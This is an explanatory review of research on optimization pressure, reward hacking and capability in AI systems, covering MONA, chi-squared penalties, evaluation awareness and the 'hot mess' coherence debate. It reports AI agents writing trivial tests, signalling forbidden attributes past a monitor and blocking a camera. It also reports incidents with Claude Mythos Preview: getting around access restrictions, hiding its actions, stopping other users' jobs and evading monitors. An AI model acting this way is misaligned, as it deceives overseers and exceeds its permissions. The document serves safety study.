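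Other rewards are more likely to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A coding agent's share of passed tests can't exceed 100%, so it is safe from this failure, though not from the exploit in the scoring script. Capability could also matter, because a stronger model might produce an answer that the proxy overrates by a million points, while a weak one may never do so. Kwa and colleagues didn't test whether tails grow heavier as models improve.

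### Watching where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty on an agent's actions with a chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalty that also covers the situations the agent reaches.

KL divergence uses the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become, while χ² divergence uses the ratio itself. Both are averages weighted by how often each outcome now occurs. Before weighting, an outcome that has become a million times likelier contributes 13.8 to the KL average and a million to the χ² average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a χ² divergence of 9. Another model with that χ² limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to about 0.3%, which is far below the 20% possible under the matching KL limit but still 300 times what the quantilizer's cap allows.

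The theorem behind the penalty starts from a proxy that has a correlation of *r* with the true reward while the base policy is in control. It measures gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) ).

With *r* at 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 6.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.625. If the agent needed a χ² of 25 for the same proxy gain, the lower limit would be −1.25, so the true reward could fall. Like Taylor's bound, this bound holds however capable the agent is, as long as the base policy and the correlation stay the same.

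Penalizing actions alone can miss a series of small changes that add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the insulin task, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin each time, so every action looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the states the agent reaches catches this.

They compared the penalties in five settings. In the gardening task, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears wet. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

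| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Gardening | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the policy it started from. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, most of the extra gain came from including states, since a KL penalty on both states and actions reached −48.9. In the gardening task, using χ² instead of KL made a large difference. Penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing states and actions for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that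 acts over many steps.

These results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, but a developer who can't measure the true reward has to guess the strength. χ² penalties on states and actions did tend to work over a wider range of strengths.

### Removing the reward for long schemes

An agent can also exploit a proxy by using early steps to make a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

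Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces each action according to all the reward that follows it. If an agent weakens a test at step 1 and gets a high score at step 2, training makes both actions more likely. Under MONA, training reinforces each action using only that step's immediate reward, plus an approval score from an overseer who judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task. The high score at step 2 therefore doesn't reinforce weakening the test at step 1. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

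Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. The MONA model had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

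The second setting involved loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

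The third experiment comes closest to varying pressure alone. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box go in. The agent can collect points for two boxes if it blocks the camera with one of them. The researchers gave the agent a complete model of the world and changed only how many future steps of reward it optimized for. With a short horizon and good approval scores, it pushed in one box as intended. With a longer horizon, it blocked the camera. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the exploit came from the added pressure toward distant rewards. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit.

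The method depends on the overseer judging actions before seeing how they turn out. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the exploit returned.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. A designer has to make each step small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, and a more capable agent can do more in one step. Farquhar and colleagues concede that for strongly superhuman systems the steps may have to be very short. The agent could also pursue a long scheme for reasons that didn't come from MONA training.

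### What the limits cost

All of these methods sacrifice some proxy score, and part of that loss is a loss of real performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in a game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. With perfect approval scores, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the scores instead reflect how well an expert would be expected to do after each action, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

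Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most of the safer designs it discusses had not been tested in leading AI systems. It calls for experiments to find out how much they reduce performance and whether they can compete with ordinary training. The exception is short-horizon training with approval, which the paper suggests could work even for superhuman systems, because people can often recognize a good step that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because those could do only limited damage. That reasoning is weaker for agents like the ones that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

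*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a principled limit on optimization because they can't locate the point where it turns harmful. To find that point, they would have to know how the proxy's errors are distributed, which requires knowing the true objective, and nobody can write that down in full. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize past the limit.

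The argument is a good reason to set some limit, but a developer who can't find the breaking point doesn't know where to set it. A quantilizer partly avoids this problem, since its designer needs to know only how much harm the base distribution does, which is easier to estimate from experience. Restricting capacity may backfire, because the smallest models that Rafailov and colleagues trained relied most on crude features such as length. The paper also treats severe failure as the plausible default, which is hard to reconcile with the small worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, where the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments.

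Limiting optimization is easier to justify for some tasks than for others. In Go, the proxy is winning, which is exactly what the developers want, so a limit would sacrifice brilliant moves without preventing any exploits. For an agent that runs a business or a power grid, the proxy matches what the developers want much less closely, and an unforeseen strategy is more likely to be an exploit. Developers could limit optimization only in tasks where the proxy can't be trusted.

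Competition may still push developers to drop the limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the time and computing power spent on safety as an "alignment tax", and argues that developers in the race between the United States and China are rationally choosing to minimize it. Its main example is the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories. This is weak evidence that developers will drop limits on optimization, since a company can close a safety team and keep its KL penalties. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep these penalties, because a chatbot trained without them can end up writing nonsense.

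The incentive therefore depends on whether a limit improves something the developer measures or customers notice. In the programming experiment, a company that looked only at reward would have preferred ordinary training, while one that ran better tests would have chosen MONA because it produced better programs. In the loan experiment, ordinary training produced more accurate decisions by the company's own measure, so a company would need another reason, such as a law against discrimination, to accept the lower score.

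Limits that guard against very rare disasters are the hardest to defend commercially. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a million, and a company lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 to match a competitor's results. The upper bound on the exploit's probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, but a test of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly find no exploits at either setting. The company would see better scores and no sign of added risk, and could make the same change again for its next release.

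## Does capability add load even when no proxy is pushed hard?

Quantilizers, penalties and short horizons all limit optimization pressure, so they protect a safety margin only if pressure erodes it. The original erosion argument is about capability itself. Its best defence is that a more capable system can strain its safeguards even if nobody pushes it hard toward any score. Such a system does more damage when it errs, gets into situations nobody has tested, can tell a test from real use, and can use extra resources for almost any goal. In some of these cases, though, optimization pressure also contributes without being noticed.

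### Larger mistakes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was its best-aligned so far, meaning it came closest to behaving as its developers intended, but also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the explanation, which compares the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the experienced one leads harder climbs in more remote places.

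Anthropic's system card for the model, a report that developers publish alongside a new model, lists three ways in which ability raises the risk. A more capable model does more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often does a task in ways an ordinary user wouldn't expect, which makes casual supervision harder. And people can usefully give it more freedom, so they tend to watch it less. Poorer supervision shrinks the margin by weakening the safeguard rather than by adding load.

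Larger mistakes can use up a safety margin even without optimization pressure. In the earlier coding example, the more capable agent's expected true value without pressure was 1.09, because its rare exploits did only 10 units of harm each. If the agent also controls a company's servers and each exploit does 10,000 units of harm, the expected value falls to −8.9. A reviewer who misses one bad action in a thousand may be good enough when each does 10 units of harm, but far too weak when each does 10,000.

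Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Behaviour related to deception fell by more than half compared with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Unwanted high-stakes actions also became much rarer, but they tended to have worse consequences when they did occur. Anthropic judged that the lower frequency of errors did not make up for their greater severity. It attributes the increase in risk to the model's greater ability and the new uses this allows, not to any decline in alignment. This is probably the most direct evidence for the erosion argument as first stated, although it is a company's judgement of its own model and not a measurement.

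Later assessments also reported higher risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed that increase to its own greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change is weaker evidence about the role of ability.

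Pressure played a part in the incidents with Mythos Preview. Earlier versions used internally at Anthropic got around access restrictions and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Early versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when testers told them to optimize only for one goal in a competitive setting. The model seems to have overstepped because it was pushing toward a result, and its ability let it go as far as it did.

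Some incidents required little optimization pressure. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. A weaker system could misjudge the request the same way, but people would be less likely to have given it enough access to do so much damage.

### Situations nobody has tested

Anthropic's tests had not shown how serious these problems could be, because its automated audits were poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which they occurred. Staff had given the model more freedom in such sessions because it seemed unusually reliable. Because the model was so capable, they had used it for work beyond the range of the tests the company relied on.

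The number of situations to test can grow faster than the number of skills a system has. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with 20 has 190. Testers with time for 45 pairs can cover every pair for the first agent but less than a quarter of them for the second.

Some researchers reply to this argument that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect it. Whether an untested situation is dangerous therefore depends on how it differs from the tested ones. A system that could overpower its supervisors would be in a very different situation from one that couldn't, but it would be dangerous only if it also had some inclination to use that power.

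Pressure makes gaps in testing much more costly, because a system driven toward a high score will favour whatever exploits the testers missed.

### Telling a test from real use

More capable models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts that resembled ordinary use with prompts that hinted at a test. In four model families, the models' ability to tell the two apart rose with size along a regular curve. How models detect tests may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six fairly small models and found that the smaller ones relied on a prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned about its context.

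Evaluation awareness can make a margin look larger than it is. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 29% of tests, the developer will measure a cheating rate of 7.4%. If a later version recognizes 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the model cheats in real use as often as before. The 29% figure is realistic because Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about that share of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

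But recognizing a test changes the result only if the model also behaves differently in tests. In the example, ability explains the rise from 29% to 90%. Something else, such as training that rewards good behaviour in anything resembling a test, has to explain why the model cheats less when it recognizes one. Such training would put optimization pressure on a proxy.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports treating detection and behaviour separately. Across 37 open models, it found at least three weakly linked traits where people had assumed one. The only clear link was between how well a model's behaviour distinguished tests and how easily safety-framed prompts swayed it. This link did not depend on model size.

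The evidence for related abilities is also mixed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, "weakly implausible", because the best-designed study found evidence against it, and the studies that did find it couldn't rule out that models were recalling memorized facts. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating may be out of date.

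### Resources and options

Most goals are easier to achieve with money, computing power and time, so a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Turner and Tadepalli proved that a similar tendency appears even in satisficers, which settle for an outcome that is good enough, though their theorem depends on counting possible outcomes.

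Capability matters because an agent that tries to gain resources and fails may be worse off than if it hadn't tried. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task by ordinary means, and a 95% chance if it secretly takes over a second server. If its supervisors notice, they stop the task. An agent that goes unnoticed half the time would lower its chance of success to 47.5% by trying, while one that goes unnoticed 99% of the time would raise it to about 94%. Both agents have the same goal and the same drive to achieve it, but only the more capable one has a reason to take the server.

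But this holds only if the agent tries to gain the last 4 percentage points. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance doesn't need the server. The argument therefore still depends on optimization pressure, in the form of a drive to improve on a result that is already good.

To check for this danger, Anthropic looked for training tasks that rewarded broad changes to the outside world, and for tasks where power or resources would help a model earn reward. It found none that scored highly on these criteria. It also notes that training in long-range planning, which makes a system more capable, could in theory lead to power-seeking even if every rewarded outcome was harmless.

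Evidence from existing systems can't settle this question. Uuk and colleagues rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" because only a few narrow experiments had found it. They stressed that this doesn't refute the theory, which may apply only to more capable systems. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, by contrast, raises the possibility that instrumental convergence holds only weakly, or not at all, for the goals advanced AI is likely to have.

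### Asking only for a very good answer

The online writer Veedrac argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a system can be dangerous even without goals. Veedrac imagines a model that only predicts text, has no memory between answers, can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds, and has no wish to affect the world.

The model's owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. This program would be a simple agent, since it would have a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. The model proposes the program only because it is a good answer to the question.

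The owner doesn't run the program. If the owner did, it might crash or order too many paperclips. But one call to the model might also produce code to coordinate the other calls, and further calls might improve that code until the program became a powerful system for getting paperclips. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can suggest calling another model. Even if the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, the model may help invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone.

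In *Optimality is the tiger*, Veedrac concludes that being extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous things accessible, and that agents are just the most accessible of them. One commenter objected that the essay treats agency and optimization power as independent, and argued that they aren't under any reasonable definition. Another reader pointed out that a highly optimized answer can be harmless, such as a number that gives a measurement accurate to the size of an atom.

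In the paperclip story, the owner creates the optimization pressure by asking for "a better way". The model had been trained to give the best answers it could, so this short question directed all its ability toward one result. If the owner had asked for an ordinary way to get 500 paperclips, the same model would presumably have suggested buying them from a shop. By Yudkowsky's measure, an answer better than all but one in a billion ordinary answers represents about 30 bits of optimization, whether or not the system wanted anything.

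This still gives the erosion argument considerable support, because greater ability makes pressure easier to apply. A user might have to generate and score thousands of attempts to get an extreme answer from a weak model, and a developer could notice or limit such a search. With a very capable model, the user might only have to ask, so limits on training or search wouldn't be enough. A developer would also have to limit how far the model's answers could depart from ordinary ones, whatever users asked for.

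### Ability as strength

Ability can also strengthen safeguards. A system that understands its instructions better is less likely to do something nobody meant. Garrabrant gives the example of a system that takes only actions it predicts people will approve of, which gets safer as its predictions improve. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview did not refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests.

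These gains don't come automatically with each new model, and they can't be credited to ability alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card places the later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment. Anthropic also changed how it trained Mythos Preview after seeing the early incidents, and it considers some of those changes among its most effective.

A model also doesn't necessarily act on what it understands. When Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, they regularly found patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment. The model often appeared to recognize that an action was wrong while taking it. Beigi and colleagues had similarly found that correcting the reward stopped a model from using exploits but hardly changed its understanding of them.

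Better tools for checking models may matter more than the models' own understanding. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training tasks for loopholes and fixed many, though it missed some. Automated systems then screened a large share of the training transcripts. Singh and Chaudhary tried to counter evaluation awareness by removing clues from prompts and suppressing the related internal activity. Together, these steps changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had made them highly aware of being tested.

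But the models are also getting better at avoiding checks. An early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Load and strength are both rising, and Anthropic expects to have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A capable system strains a safeguard much more if it pushes steadily in one wrong direction than if it errs at random. Suppose one of 1,000 possible routes around a safeguard is open. A system that goes wrong in 1% of its tasks, and takes one route at random each time, gets through about once in 100,000 tasks. A system that deliberately tries a new route each time gets through within 1,000 attempts. If greater capability naturally led to this kind of persistence, it would bring its own pressure, and the distinction between capability and pressure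 would matter less in practice.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether capability adds load even when no proxy is pushed hard. People, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, are often a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting aims. The familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paperclip factories depends instead on a very intelligent system pursuing one goal very consistently.

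Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test this idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The table gives invented examples for a question whose right answer is 10.

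| Answers in four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 9, 11, 13, 15 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 7, 7, 13, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

All three models have the same total error, but only the one that always answers 13 behaves as if it had a wrong goal. For multiple-choice questions, the paper measures bias and variance with KL divergence. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between that average prediction and each individual one. For coding tasks, the paper records which tests each program passes.

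Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which are now old. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixing software. Their most reliable finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were substantially less consistent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar. One critic suggested instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of a question's wrong answers seem plausible than a short one can. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions, not the models.

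Telling a model to reason for longer made errors slightly more consistent in most models. Averaging several answers had a clearer effect, because it divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. For the model with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 5, averaging five answers would cut the variance to 1. An agent acting in the real world usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

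### Larger models and an imitation optimizer

Hägele and colleagues gave general knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of several sizes, measuring each question's difficulty by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about it. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

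As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on hard ones. For example, a small model might have a bias² of 4 and a variance of 4 on both kinds of question. A larger model might halve the bias² on both, but cut variance to 1 on easy questions and only to 3 on hard ones. Variance's share of the error would fall from 50% to 33% on easy questions and rise from 50% to 60% on hard ones, even though the larger model is better at both.

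The researchers also trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer. A hand-written program took steps of fixed length toward the lowest point of a valley-shaped function that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The transformers learned to predict each step from the current position, with both written out as digits. They then had to descend by following their own predictions.

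Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same were true of far more capable systems, capability alone wouldn't make them consistently pursue a wrong goal.

However, these transformers had a correct objective to learn, and the researchers believe that none of their other tasks had a seriously flawed reward either. The erosion argument, by contrast, assumes a flawed proxy. The researchers expect that with a badly specified objective, bias would come to dominate as greater ability removed other errors. For example, if the flawed objective causes a fixed error of 1 and greater ability cuts variance from 9 to 0.1, variance falls from 90% to about 9% of the total error. The researchers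 therefore see their results as a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking.

### The dispute over "coherence"

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It gives only the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, so a model that almost never fails can still count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were about as consistent as smaller models' errors or more so, and that the small transformers failed for lack of ability, so their failures are almost no evidence about a superintelligent system with a wrong goal.

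A co-author of the paper agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for a hastily written blog post about the research but defended the paper. He replied that the effect of model size was complex, but that the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust and more capable models will do longer tasks. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. The post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

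They also disagreed about a system that behaves well until it can safely pursue a goal of its own. RobertM said that the paper largely assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM told another commenter that such a system would look friendly but incoherent while anyone was measuring it. The experiments can't rule this out because they cover only behaviour under test.

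One commenter pointed out that good players of many games deliberately vary their moves, so inconsistent behaviour isn't always aimless. Another defended the paper's relevance, arguing that if AI systems tended to become very capable before acquiring the right goals, their failures should be consistent, so inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence against that danger.

Even if capable systems fail inconsistently, their failures can be disastrous. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. A comment in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people often sabotage their own plans, yet they still control the fate of gorillas.
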